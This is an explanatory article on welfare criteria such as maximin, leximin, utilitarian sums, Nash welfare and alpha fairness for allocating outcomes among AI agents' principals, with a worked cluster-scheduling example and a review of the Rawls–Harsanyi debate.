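# Maximin and other welfare criteria for allocating outcomes among AI agents

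## Agents, principals and the main welfare criteria

Maximin ranks outcomes that affect several parties by how well the worst-off party fares. Its main rivals rank them by the total, the product or a weighted sum of everyone's welfare. Economists and philosophers developed these rules to judge how a society distributes income and other goods, and engineers and computer scientists later used them to divide bandwidth, machine time and tasks. The same choice of rule arises when several AI systems, each working for someone, have to share resources or tasks.

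Suppose that three colleagues, Amara, Boris and Carmen, have one computer cluster between them overnight, and that each has an AI agent which submits jobs to it. Amara's jobs are long: the machine time that finishes one of hers would finish several of Boris's or Carmen's. The agents have narrowed the choice to four schedules. The jobs finished by morning for Amara, Boris and Carmen, in that order, would be:

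- P = (1, 20, 20)
- Q = (4, 12, 12)
- R = (5, 6, 6)
- S = (5, 6, 9)

Schedule R leaves some cluster time unused, and Schedule S uses that time to finish three more jobs for Carmen. If the agents don't agree, the cluster stays locked and nobody finishes anything. They have to decide which schedule is best for the three people taken together. More information about the jobs will not settle this, since everyone can accept all twelve numbers and still disagree about the schedule.

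Researchers already study such arrangements. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, built four simulated environments in which users hand everyday tasks to their own agents, which draw on a shared resource such as a compute budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse than when a single agent served everyone, a comparison that requires some measure of how well a group has done. Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a week-long marketplace for employees in its San Francisco office, involved real goods. In December 2025, the company's model Claude interviewed employees about their personal belongings, and AI models made all the deals on their behalf.

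### Agents, principals and utilities

An agent here is a system that acts in a shared setting and receives part of the outcome or secures it for someone else. Its principal is the person or group it acts for. In the cluster example, the twelve numbers belong to the principals, because Amara needs the finished jobs and her agent only obtains them for her.

The distinction matters because an agent can pursue something other than its principal's good. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), a paper on welfare economics with AI participants, writes U for the objective that an AI delegate pursues, W for its principal's welfare, and D = U − W for the divergence between them, which is the loss from acting through a delegate. The cluster example assumes that D is zero for all three agents. An agent may also have several principals. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) considers a single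 AI agent acting for a number of people who each discount the future at a different rate, and defines the social welfare of a strategy as the sum of their discounted payoffs.

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for one agent or principal. Each outcome therefore has a list of utilities, one per member of the group. Endriss (2010) calls this list a utility vector in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, an introduction for researchers on multi-agent systems. He calls an approach "welfarist" if it judges outcomes only by their utility vectors and so ignores who promised what to whom, or who arrived first. All the criteria below are welfarist. The example also counts one finished job as one unit of utility for everybody. This is an interpersonal comparison (a judgement that one party is better off than another, or gains more), and it could be mistaken.

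A welfare criterion, which economists also call a social welfare function, ranks outcomes for a whole group based on its members' utilities. Endriss requires the ranking to cover every pair of utility vectors and to be transitive, so if one vector is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. Most criteria do this by assigning each vector a number and ranking vectors with higher numbers higher. The criteria here also satisfy what Endriss calls anonymity, which means that an outcome keeps its place in the ranking if Amara and Boris swap utilities.

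Pareto efficiency is a weaker test than any of these criteria. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no available alternative makes some member better off without making another worse off. Schedule R fails because S gives Carmen three more jobs and leaves no one worse off. P, Q and S all pass, since switching between any two of them makes someone worse off. The test uses only each person's own ranking and makes no comparison between people, so it settles little. As Endriss points out, giving everything to one agent is Pareto efficient whenever that agent always prefers more to less.

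### The criteria and their formulas

The utilities of the n members are u₁, …, uₙ, and u₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ u₍ₙ₎ are the same numbers sorted from lowest to highest.

The utilitarian criterion adds the utilities up:

W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

The rationale for summing welfare is that a unit of welfare counts the same whoever receives it. According to Endriss, this sum and Pareto efficiency were the two most widely used criteria in the early literature on multi-agent systems. A designer can still give one principal extra weight by multiplying that principal's payoffs by the weight before summing, as *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* notes.

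Maximin takes the lowest utility alone:

W = min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)

Under maximin, an outcome is only as good for the group as it is for the member who has least. Much of the technical literature calls this measure egalitarian or Rawlsian welfare, the latter after the philosopher John Rawls, who defended a similar principle for the basic institutions of a society.

Leximin is maximin with a tie-breaking rule. It compares two outcomes by sorting each utility vector from lowest to highest and comparing the lowest entries. If those are equal, it compares the second-lowest, and so on until a pair differs. The outcome with the larger entry in that pair ranks higher. The worst-off agents keep absolute priority, but once nothing more can be done for them, the next worst-off count too. Endriss reports that when utilities can be any real numbers, no function that assigns a single number to each vector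 reproduces the leximin ranking, so leximin has no formula like those given for the other criteria.

Nash welfare multiplies the members' gains:

W = (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

Here dᵢ is the disagreement point, what party i gets if the parties agree on nothing. The product comes from John Nash's 1950 solution to the bargaining problem. Its rationale is that gains should count in proportion, so doubling any party's gain raises the product by the same amount. The product depends on both the size of the total and how evenly the parties share it. Endriss illustrates this with the vectors (4, 4) and (2, 6), which both sum to 8 but have products of 16 and 12. The formula assumes that every party gains something over its disagreement point. If two parties fell below theirs, the two negative factors would multiply to a positive number.

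The prioritarian criterion is a sum again, but it first passes each utility through a function g that always rises and rises ever more slowly:

W = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ)

A given gain thus counts for more the lower the recipient's utility, but a large enough gain to someone better off can still outweigh it. If g is the square root, raising someone's utility from 1 to 4 counts as much as raising someone else's from 4 to 9, although the first gain is three units and the second is five. Prioritarianism includes one criterion for each choice of g, and these criteria can disagree sharply.

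The generalised Gini criterion attaches weights to positions in the sorted list:

W = w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎, with w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ > 0

Siddique, Li and Cao (2026), in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, take the generalized Gini welfare function from a 1981 paper by Weymark, with weights that add up to 1, and use it to train software that serves several users at once. Like prioritarianism, it gives more weight to worse-off members, but the weight depends only on rank, so the lowest-placed member gets weight w₁ however large or small the gap to the next. If the weights don't have to strictly decrease from the lowest utility to the highest, equal weights give the utilitarian ranking, and a weight of 1 on the lowest utility with 0 on the rest gives maximin. Endriss adds that with weights of 1, c, c² and so on, the ranking approaches leximin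 as c shrinks towards zero.

A sufficiency threshold works from a level t that counts as enough. One common version ranks outcomes by the total shortfall below it, the smaller the better:

W = −[max(0, t − u₁) + max(0, t − u₂) + … + max(0, t − uₙ)]

Sufficientarianism holds that everyone should have enough, and that gains above a threshold t do not affect the comparison. A simpler version counts how many members reach t.

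### The four schedules compared

With the disagreement point at zero for everyone, since a locked cluster finishes no jobs, the criteria rank the schedules as follows.

| Criterion | P = (1, 20, 20) | Q = (4, 12, 12) | R = (5, 6, 6) | S = (5, 6, 9) | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (sum) | 41 | 28 | 17 | 20 | P |
| Prioritarian, g = square root | 9.94 | 8.93 | 7.14 | 7.69 | P |
| Nash welfare (product) | 400 | 576 | 180 | 270 | Q |
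| Generalised Gini, weights 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | 4.80 | 5.60 | 5.20 | 5.35 | Q |
| Maximin (lowest utility) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | R and S tie |
| Leximin (place in the ranking) | 4th | 3rd | 2nd | 1st | S |
| Sufficiency, shortfall below t = 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | R and S tie |

The Gini value of Q is 0.8 × 4 + 0.15 × 12 + 0.05 × 12 = 5.6. Leximin ranks S above R because the two outcomes have the same lowest utility, 5, and the same middle utility, 6, but the highest utility is 9 in S and only 6 in R. Maximin compares only the lowest utilities, so it ranks R and S equally, although S is better for Carmen and worse for nobody. An outcome ranked top by maximin therefore need not be Pareto efficient, but one ranked top by leximin always is.

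Some of these results depend heavily on the numbers the designer chooses. More equal Gini weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 rank P first, while weights of 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03 rank S first. Raising the sufficiency threshold from 5 to 10 moves Q to the top, because its total shortfall is then 6, compared with 9 for P and 10 for S. A designer who names a prioritarian, Gini or sufficiency criterion without specifying its function, weights or threshold therefore leaves most of the decision open.

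In some allocation problems, one allocation is best under every criterion. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), in which two AI agents debate how to divide resources among several people, calls a problem non-degenerate for a given set of criteria when no single allocation is best under all of them. The choice among the four schedules is non-degenerate. Without P and Q, S is best or tied for best under every criterion in the table, so it is an acceptable answer whichever criterion is used.

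### A family with one parameter

The sum, the product and leximin look like unrelated ideas, but a single formula connects them. For a number a ≥ 0, let

W = the sum over all members of u^(1−a) / (1 − a), when a is not 1

W = the sum over all members of log u, when a = 1

Engineers call this family alpha fairness. The survey *Operational Research* (2023) credits it to Mo and Walrand in 2000 and mentions a later derivation from axioms by Lan and colleagues. The formula requires positive utilities when a is 1 or more. *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation* (2022) subtracts 1 from the numerator, giving (u^(1−a) − 1)/(1 − a). This shifts every outcome's total by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. The new expression tends to log u as a approaches 1, which explains the use of the logarithm at a = 1.

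At a = 0 the formula is the plain sum, and P ranks first. At a = 1 it is a sum of logarithms, which equals the logarithm of the product, so the ranking matches that of Nash welfare with the disagreement point at zero, and Q ranks first. Engineers call this case proportional fairness, and *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) reports that it is widely used in telecommunications. At a = 4 each member contributes −1/(3u³). The totals are −0.3334 for P, −0.0056 for Q, −0.0058 for R and −0.0047 for S, so S ranks first. P is best up to an a of roughly 0.85, Q from there to roughly 3.25, and S beyond that. The square root in the table corresponds to a = 1/2, which is why it still ranked P first, as the sum does. Every member of the family with a above zero is prioritarian.

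The parameter a measures how much priority the worse-off receive. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) shows that if member i has less than member j, a small gain to i makes up for a loss to j that is (uⱼ/uᵢ)^a times as large. Under schedule Q, Carmen has three times as many finished jobs as Amara. At a = 0, a small gain to Amara offsets an equal loss to Carmen. At a = 1 it offsets a loss three times as large, and at a = 4 it offsets one 81 times as large.

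As a grows without bound, the family approaches what is more accurately called leximin, though descriptions usually name maximin. The term for the smallest utility comes to dominate the sum, so the outcome with the higher minimum wins. If two outcomes have the same minimum, those terms cancel and the next-smallest utility decides. *Fair Influence Maximization* (2020), a paper on spreading information fairly across communities, proves that maximising a sum of this type is equivalent to choosing the leximin option once the parameter is extreme enough. At any finite a, the formula increases with every member's utility, so its maximiser is always Pareto efficient and R can never tie with S.

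How large a must be to match leximin depends on the options. Suppose a fifth schedule offered (4.9, 100, 100), counting part-finished jobs. At a = 4 it would beat S comfortably, although its worst-off member has less than Amara has under S. S returns to the top only when a reaches about 10. For any fixed, finite list of options, some value of a reproduces leximin, but no single value does so for every list, which is consistent with leximin having no formula.

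Other criteria range between the utilitarian sum and maximin according to a parameter, Δ, measured in units of utility. They are utilitarian when Δ is zero and maximin when it is infinite. Williams and Cookson proposed two such criteria in 2000 for groups of two, and later writers extended the approach. *Operational Research* suggests that Δ may have a practical interpretation, whereas the parameter a has none. Williams and Cookson called these threshold criteria, but Δ is not a level of utility that counts as enough, unlike t in a sufficiency criterion.

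### Two other rules called maximin

Two rules from neighbouring fields share the name, and both turn up in work on AI agents.

The statistician Abraham Wald used maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty. A single decision-maker lists the possible states of the world, notes the worst result of each available act, and chooses the act whose worst result is best. Suppose Boris's agent can run his jobs on cheap machines, which finish 20 jobs on a quiet night and 2 on a busy one, or on reserved machines, which finish 8 either way. An agent following Wald's rule would choose the reserved machines, however unlikely a busy night is. The welfare criterion uses the same arithmetic, but it is applied to different people in one outcome, whereas Wald's rule is applied to one person's results in different states of the world. Someone can accept either rule without the other. For example, a utilitarian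 might add up everyone's utility within each state and still judge an act by its worst state. Rawls draws on the parallel when he defends maximin by imagining people who choose principles behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which position in society will be theirs.

In game theory the maximin value of a player is the payoff that the player can guarantee against any behaviour of the others. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, also calls it the security value and writes it as

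maxᵢ min₋ᵢ uᵢ

where the player i chooses a strategy to make its own payoff uᵢ as large as possible, on the assumption that all the others (written −i) choose theirs to make it as small as possible. In a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that this guaranteed amount equals the lowest payoff to which the opponent can hold the player. The utility being maximised here is the player's own, and the welfare of the group does not enter.

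The two meanings of maximin lead to different outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two agents each either cooperate or defect. In Garrido-Merchán's version, both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. An agent that cooperates risks getting 0, while one that defects is sure of at least 1, so the security value is 1 and an agent can guarantee it by defecting. If both agents play for security, they end up at (1, 1). Maximin as a welfare criterion ranks (3, 3) first, because the worse-off agent gets 3 there, compared with 1 if both defect and 0 if only one does.

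## Arguments for maximin and the objections to it

The best-known argument for putting the worst-off first comes from John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he looked for principles other than utilitarianism to govern a society's basic institutions, such as its constitution and economic system. The economist John Harsanyi started from much the same thought experiment as Rawls but concluded that society should maximise average utility.

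### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

Rawls asks which principles people would agree to if nobody could tailor them to his own case. A man who knew he was rich might propose that taxes for welfare are unjust, and a man who knew he was poor would probably propose the opposite. Rawls therefore imagines a meeting, the original position, at which a veil of ignorance hides such information. The parties don't know their class, talents, aims in life, attitude to risk or generation, or how rich their society is. They do know general facts about economics, politics and psychology. Each wants to do as well as possible, takes no interest in how the others do, and feels no envy.

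The parties have the same information and reason in the same way, so an argument that convinces one convinces all, and their agreement is the same as the choice of one person picked at random. That person doesn't know his own aims, so he can't rank outcomes by how well they serve those aims. Rawls therefore has the parties compare shares of primary goods, which are useful whatever a person's plans, such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth.

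The parties begin from equal shares, because none of them can secure more or has a reason to accept less. But some inequalities leave everyone better off than equality would, for instance when higher pay persuades people to train for difficult work. Parties who feel no envy have no reason to reject these inequalities. To settle how much inequality to allow, Rawls takes the standpoint of those who have least. This leads him to the difference principle, under which social and economic inequalities are just only if they benefit the least advantaged. For example, someone who starts out among the entrepreneurs has better prospects than someone who starts out among the unskilled labourers. The principle allows that gap only if closing it would leave the labourers even worse off.

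A party might prefer to gamble on a principle with a higher average and a lower minimum. To explain why the parties would not, Rawls turns to the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty. He accepts that it is a poor guide in general, but thinks it reasonable where three conditions hold:

1. The chooser has no sound basis for estimating probabilities.
2. The chooser cares little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees.
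3. The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Rawls argues that the original position meets all three conditions. The veil removes almost all evidence about probabilities, and the parties have to justify their choice to descendants who must live with it. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) argues that the second condition is met because his principles guarantee a satisfactory minimum, which leaves little reason to try for more. He bases his case for the third on what rival principles might permit. For example, he says that maximising utility could, on some views, justify serfdom or other serious losses of liberty.

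These conditions don't support maximin equally well. The third gives the parties a reason to exclude intolerable outcomes, but a rule that maximised average utility above a guaranteed floor would exclude them too. To justify maximin over that rule, the parties must also care little about gains above the minimum. This is the second condition, and it is the hardest to defend. Course notes from Pomona College similarly describe the third condition as persuasive by itself and the second as much harder to judge, largely because Rawls's support for it lies elsewhere in the book. *The maximin rule argument for Rawls's principles of justice* (1985) instead argues that the maximin rule, applied to the parties' task, would not pick Rawls's principles over the listed alternatives, and that his text gives three incompatible accounts of that task.

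Rawls has other arguments that don't depend on caution about risk. The parties must choose principles that they could honour however things turn out, and he doubts that people who did badly under a utilitarian arrangement could accept lower prospects for life so that others might have more. *The Strains of Commitment*, which takes its title from Rawls's phrase for this problem, treats the argument as independent of the maximin rule. Rawls also argues that nobody deserves their natural talents or their starting place in society, so the lucky should gain from their luck only on terms that help the less fortunate. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) calls the maximin criterion and the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty "two very different things" and promises reasons for the criterion that are completely independent of the rule.

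### What the difference principle covers

The difference principle is narrower than the maximin formula, partly because it applies to primary goods rather than utility. Two people with the same liberties, opportunities and income count as equally well placed, even if one is content and the other miserable. Rawls calls health, vigour and intelligence natural primary goods, which institutions influence but don't directly distribute, and he omits them from his list of the chief goods at society's disposal.

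It also compares social positions by the life prospects that come with them. The "least advantaged" is a representative person, such as the typical unskilled worker, rather than one unlucky individual. The principle applies to the basic structure of society, meaning the major institutions that assign rights and divide the benefits of cooperation.

Finally, the difference principle governs only the inequalities that remain after two other requirements are met. Everyone must have the same basic liberties, including the vote, freedom of speech and freedom from arbitrary arrest, and no economic gain can make up for a loss of these. Positions of authority must also be open to all under fair equality of opportunity.

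### Harsanyi's equal-chance argument

Harsanyi had published a version of the veil in 1953, four years before Rawls's first paper on the idea. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, agrees that a moral judgement is one that a person makes while setting aside his own position. He disagrees about the decision rule. His chooser assumes the same chance, 1/n, of occupying each of the n positions in society, and maximises expected utility:

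(1/n)u₁ + (1/n)u₂ + … + (1/n)uₙ

This is the average utility of the group. With a fixed number of members it gives the same ranking as the sum. (Harsanyi also derived a weighted sum from a set of axioms, which is a separate result.)

In the cluster example, suppose that Amara, Boris and Carmen had to choose a schedule before learning which jobs were theirs. With an equal chance of each position, each of them would expect 13.7 finished jobs under schedule P, 9.3 under Q and 6.7 under S. Harsanyi's chooser takes P and accepts a one-in-three risk of finishing only one job. A maximin chooser takes S or R, where the worst position still gets five finished jobs.

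According to Harsanyi, Rawls grants that equal probabilities are the reasonable ones if the parties use probabilities at all, but rejects using probabilities that rest on no evidence. Harsanyi answers that nobody can avoid using them. Suppose you can have either $100 if a certain candidate wins an election or $100 if she loses. Choosing the first bet implies a probability of at least one half that she wins, and choosing the second implies at most one half. In the same way, he argues, a party who follows maximin acts as if he were certain, or nearly certain, to end up worst off, and nothing could justify that estimate. Harsanyi also argues that Rawls's point about descendants counts against maximin, since anyone other than the worst-off person could complain about an ancestor who had voted to give the worst-off undue priority.

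Harsanyi's betting example shows only that a choice between two bets is consistent with some probability. To conclude that a rational person has probabilities for everything, one must also accept the axioms of his decision theory. People can also act cautiously without believing that the worst will happen, and Rawls says explicitly that the parties don't believe it. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the disagreement is moral and not technical. On his account, Rawls designed his model to express autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's assumption of equal chances expresses an ideal of impersonality. If he is right, decision theory can't settle whether the parties behind the veil should use probabilities, because each answer depends on a view about what people owe one another.

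Harsanyi's paper is best known for its counterexamples. In one, you live in New York and have two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one in the city and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, and the worst outcome of staying is a poor job. Maximin therefore requires staying, no matter how safe the flight is or how good the Chicago job is.

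In another, a doctor has one dose of an antibiotic and two patients with pneumonia. Patient A is otherwise healthy. Patient B has terminal cancer, and the drug would give him a few more months. Harsanyi says that the difference principle assigns the dose to B, who is plainly the less fortunate, while utilitarianism and common sense assign it to A. (Others might prefer to toss a coin.)

The second verdict depends on how one measures utility. If utility means remaining months of life, treating A might give the two patients (480, 0) and treating B might give (0, 3). The minimum is zero in both cases, so maximin ranks the options equally and leximin favors treating A. Maximin selects B only if B untreated counts as worse off than A untreated, for instance because he has also lived with cancer. Harsanyi's other example avoids this difficulty. Society can spend a surplus either on teaching higher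 mathematics to a gifted student who longs to study it or on training a person with a severe intellectual disability, who might learn to tie his shoelaces. The second person is worse off either way, so maximin requires spending the surplus on him even though he gains very little.

Rawls defends such priorities with Kant's principle that people should treat one another as ends and never only as means. He thinks that giving someone lower prospects so that others can have higher ones would violate this principle. Harsanyi replies that denying a person resources he had no prior claim to doesn't use him as a means, and that even if it did, denying the student an education for a trivial benefit to someone else would be a more serious violation.

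### Objections to maximin and replies

The flight example is an objection to extreme aversion to risk. Rawls raises a similar difficulty, in which one option yields either 0 or n and another yields either 1/n or 1. Maximin selects the second for every n, because 1/n is more than 0. That is defensible at n = 2, but at n = 1,000,000 it gives up the chance of a million to guarantee a millionth. The best reply is that Rawls never recommended the rule for cases like the flight, where his first two conditions fail because airlines' accident rates are known and the traveller cares a great deal about the better job. The objection still applies to anyone whose only argument for maximin is caution behind the veil. Leximin is just as cautious, whereas a chooser with equal chances and a limited aversion to risk would maximise a prioritarian sum. A floor guards only against the worst results.

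Maximin also places no limit on how much others may lose for a small gain to the worst off. Suppose one agent has 5 units of utility and a million agents have 100 each. A change would raise the one to 5.01 and lower each of the million to 6. By maximin this is an improvement, because the lowest utility rises by 0.01, even though the others lose 94 million units in total. Rawls discusses this objection using a case where a billion-dollar gain for the better placed depends on whether the least favoured gain or lose a penny. He replies that the difference principle isn't meant for such abstract possibilities. He argues that institutions can't shift goods between people in every combination, and that where liberties are equal and positions open, larger rewards at the top come only with improvements at the bottom.

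That claim may be true of economies, but it doesn't protect software that has to choose from whatever options it receives. Leximin doesn't help either, since it also favors the change. A prioritarian sum with g as the square root rejects it, with a gain of about 0.002 against losses of about 7.6 million. In the family with parameter a, the sum favors the change only once a reaches about 87. The result under a sufficiency floor depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 5, nobody falls short either way, so a second criterion such as the sum can decide against the change. A threshold of 5.5 supports the change, because only the one agent falls short and the change reduces that shortfall. A threshold of 7 rules it out, because the change would leave a million agents below the threshold.

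Maximin also ignores how many agents would benefit. Suppose we can either raise one agent from 4 to 6 or raise a thousand agents from 5 to 50 each. Maximin favors helping the one agent, and would do so even if the thousand were a billion. It can ignore numbers even among the worst off. If ten agents have 1 unit each and nine of them could rise to 10, maximin counts this as no improvement because the tenth still has 1. Leximin corrects the second result but not the first. A prioritarian sum corrects both, as does a shortfall measure with a threshold of 10.

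A defender of maximin can reply that nobody enjoys the total of a thousand people's gains, since each person has only his own life. Rawls denies that a greater total good makes up for the hardships of some. This reply is convincing when many small conveniences would otherwise outweigh one person's ruin. It is much less convincing in the example above, where each of the thousand started barely better off than the one and would gain over twenty times as much.

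Some needs can use up everything a group has. Harsanyi imagines an extremely expensive treatment that would very slightly improve the condition of one person with a severe disability. Maximin requires the treatment, even if paying for it means denying higher education to some of the most brilliant people in society. To see how this happens, suppose the cluster has 100 machine-hours to divide. Each of Boris's and Carmen's jobs takes one hour, each of Amara's takes 50, and part-finished jobs count.

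| Criterion | Hours for Amara | Jobs finished (Amara, Boris, Carmen) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0 | 0, 50, 50 |
| Prioritarian, g = square root | 1.0 | 0.02, 49.5, 49.5 |
| Nash welfare | 33.3 | 0.67, 33.3, 33.3 |
| Sufficiency, shortfall below t = 20 | 60 | 1.2, 20, 20 |
| Maximin and leximin | 96.2 | 1.9, 1.9, 1.9 |

Under the utilitarian criterion, any division of the hours between Boris and Carmen is equally good. If Amara's jobs took 1,000 hours each, maximin would give her 99.8 of the 100 hours, and everyone would finish about a tenth of a job. The floor of 20 jobs limits what she can take from the others, because an hour given to Boris or Carmen reduces the shortfall more than an hour given to her. Boris and Carmen therefore get enough hours to reach 20 jobs each, and Amara's agent gets the rest.

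Rawls replies that the difference principle doesn't require society to even out handicaps as if everyone were to run the same race. It can even favour education for the better endowed, provided that this improves the long-term prospects of the least favoured. He also measures advantage by social primary goods, which don't include health, so an ill or disabled person isn't automatically the least advantaged. This reply defends the principle by leaving severe need to some other part of morality. It doesn't work for maximin applied to utilities, because a person with the lowest utility counts as the worst off even if illness is the cause.

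Maximin gives no value to gains above the minimum, so schedules R and S tie. Leximin fully answers this objection, and according to Harsanyi, Rawls favours this lexical form of his principle when a more specific one is needed. But leximin uses such gains only to break ties, so it would still rank R, with 5, 6 and 6 jobs, above a schedule with 4.99, 60 and 90. A prioritarian sum gives every gain some weight. A floor makes the problem worse because it ignores everyone's gains above the threshold, including those of the worst-off.

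The last objection is that maximin disregards responsibility. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that whether a distribution is just depends on how it came about, through work, gifts and exchange, and that a principle based only on who ends up with what treats goods as if they had appeared from nowhere. Ronald Dworkin accepted that people should not be worse off because of bad luck in their talents, but held that they should bear the consequences of their own choices. The difference principle applies regardless of why someone belongs to the least advantaged group. If Amara finished few jobs because she ignored the instructions for submitting them, maximin gives her the same priority as if her machine had failed.

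Rawls's first reply is that even the willingness to make an effort depends on a fortunate upbringing. That reasoning is too sweeping, because it would leave nobody responsible for anything. His better reply is that the difference principle sets the rules of an economy and doesn't correct each result, so once fair rules are in place, people keep what they earn under them. Leximin, a floor and a prioritarian sum all fail to resolve the objection because they depend only on utilities. A designer who wants choices to matter has to change what the utilities measure, for example by counting the machine time offered to Amara instead of the jobs she finished.

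### Levelling down

The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a different problem, for people who think that equality is good in itself. Suppose that the only way to make everyone equal is to reduce the better off to the level of the worst off. In Parfit's example, a society in which some people are blind could make everyone equal in sight by blinding the rest. Someone who values equality for itself may oppose this overall, but has to admit that it would make things better in one respect. Parfit found that hard to believe, since the change would benefit no one.

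The objection applies directly to measures of equality. Schedule S has 5, 6 and 9 jobs. Cancelling enough of Boris's and Carmen's jobs to leave 5 each reduces the gap between the highest and the lowest from 4 to 0, so a rule that minimises the gap ranks the levelled schedule above S. Mixed objectives can have the same flaw. If a designer maximises the total minus λ times the gap, S scores 20 − 4λ and the levelled schedule scores 15, so the levelled schedule scores higher whenever λ is above 1.25.

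Maximin never prefers levelling down, because taking something from a better-off member either leaves the lowest utility unchanged or reduces it. At worst maximin is indifferent, as here, where the lowest utility is 5 before and after. Leximin and the prioritarian sum rank the levelled schedule below S, and so does the generalised Gini criterion, whose value always falls when anyone's utility falls. These criteria favour the worse-off because of how little they have, and equality matters only as far as it helps them. Parfit called the general idea the priority view, which gave prioritarianism its name.

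### Objections to the utilitarian criterion

The utilitarian criterion also has counterexamples, many of which reverse the cases above. It can require a few people to bear severe losses in order to increase the total. Schedule P, for example, leaves Amara with one job so that her colleagues can have 20 each. Rawls's examples of slavery and serfdom are extreme cases of the same problem.

Utilitarians usually reply with facts about people, such as that an extra unit of income does more for someone poor than for someone rich. If people are alike and production doesn't suffer, the largest total then comes from equal incomes, and a society with slaves would almost never have the highest total. This reply works for goods like money but less well for the cluster, where the sum still ranks P first even if each person's utility is the square root of the jobs finished. Rawls also objects to resting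 the answer on such facts, because it makes people's liberties depend on calculations that could turn out the other way. He thinks the parties would rather secure their liberties directly.

A related complaint is that adding up utilities treats a group like one person. Someone may sensibly accept pain today for a greater pleasure tomorrow, because the same person gets both. But if Amara gets the pain and Boris gets the pleasure, Amara isn't compensated. Adding up utilities also ignores how they are distributed, so (1, 20, 20) and (13, 14, 14) count as equally good. A utilitarian can answer that the sum gives every person's interests the same weight, which is a demanding kind of respect. Harsanyi argues that maximin treats people unequally, by discriminating against some people's legitimate needs merely because they are healthy, gifted or not desperately poor.

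Maximizing the sum also favors those who turn resources into utility efficiently. In the table of machine-hours, Amara gets nothing, because 50 hours produce one job for her and 50 jobs for Boris. If a disability caused this difference, she would lose through both the disability and the allocation. Nozick imagines a "utility monster" that gains more from any resource than others lose by giving it up, and so receives everything. A utilitarian can reply that no such creature exists and that human beings differ much less than this. Rawls's reply about the billion dollars and the penny is similar. Both replies are weaker for software agents, because people write their utility functions and could write ones that produce these extreme cases.

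Rawls argues that utilitarianism can weaken self-respect. When institutions openly ask some citizens to accept less so that the total can grow, those citizens may find it harder to believe that their lives matter. A utilitarian can count that damage as lost utility and choose institutions that avoid it. Rawls answers that a society must publicly acknowledge its principles. Even if people would be happier believing in the difference principle, a society can't teach it to them while following utilitarianism.

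Harsanyi concedes two further objections, at least against classical utilitarianism. The first is that if our duty is always to produce the most good, heroic self-sacrifice is merely doing one's duty, which he calls a serious shortcoming. His remedy is to count the utility people get from being free of burdensome obligations, which makes a more relaxed moral code better on balance. The second is that a utilitarian calculation could require a society to save well over half of its national income for later generations, as Frank Ramsey showed in 1928. Harsanyi thinks Ramsey overestimated how much extra wealth would do for people who were already rich. Maximin has the opposite problem. If technical progress will make later generations richer anyway, any saving takes from the poorer to give to the richer, so under the difference principle a society should save nothing. Rawls saw this and added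 the assumption that the parties care about their descendants, which Harsanyi calls ad hoc.

The utilitarian criterion needs more information than maximin because it compares the sizes of different people's gains and losses, while maximin only requires identifying who is worst off and what would improve that person's position. Harsanyi accepts that utilitarian judgements are often uncertain as a result. He thinks this uncertainty reflects real moral problems, and that a sharper rule would give definite but wrong answers.

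### Rawls on small-scale choices

Rawls had a general answer to the examples of the doctor and the student. As Harsanyi quotes him, Rawls wrote in his 1974 paper that the criterion isn't meant for questions such as how a doctor should treat patients or a university its students, and that "Maximin is a macro not a micro principle". He had already made this distinction in his book, where he said that neither of his principles covers the distribution of particular goods to particular people known by name. He also warned there that intuitions about such allotments may be a poor guide to designing a society.

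Harsanyi called Rawls's restriction of maximin to basic institutions a "singularly inept defense". Harsanyi's small-scale examples can be enlarged at will. For instance, whether a health service should give priority to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill affects several hundred thousand people in any large country. He also asked what number of people marks the boundary between the two kinds of case, and why morality should change there. The enlarged examples are a serious difficulty for Rawls. The question about numbers is a weaker objection, because his distinction depends on the fact that basic institutions shape people's prospects over a whole life and hardly anyone can opt out of them, not on how many people are affected.

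The difference principle doesn't cover the four schedules, because the members are named individuals, the good is finished jobs, the effects last one night, and nobody has secured equal liberties first. Rawls's argument therefore doesn't support a designer who cites him for programming the agents to maximise the lowest number of jobs. The rule may still be a good one in this setting. Perhaps each colleague needs some finished work to have a reason to stay in the arrangement, or perhaps nobody can say how much Carmen's twentieth job is worth compared with Amara's second. Harsanyi himself accepted maximin as an approximation in work on taxation, partly because it needs less detailed comparisons of utility. Rawls's reasoning comes closer to applying where agents operate under the lasting rules of a system that very many people depend on and can't easily leave, such as one that allocates medical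 care or access to work. Even there, a designer would have to say which primary goods are at stake, which groups count as positions, and which liberties come first.

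## What each criterion assumes about comparing welfare

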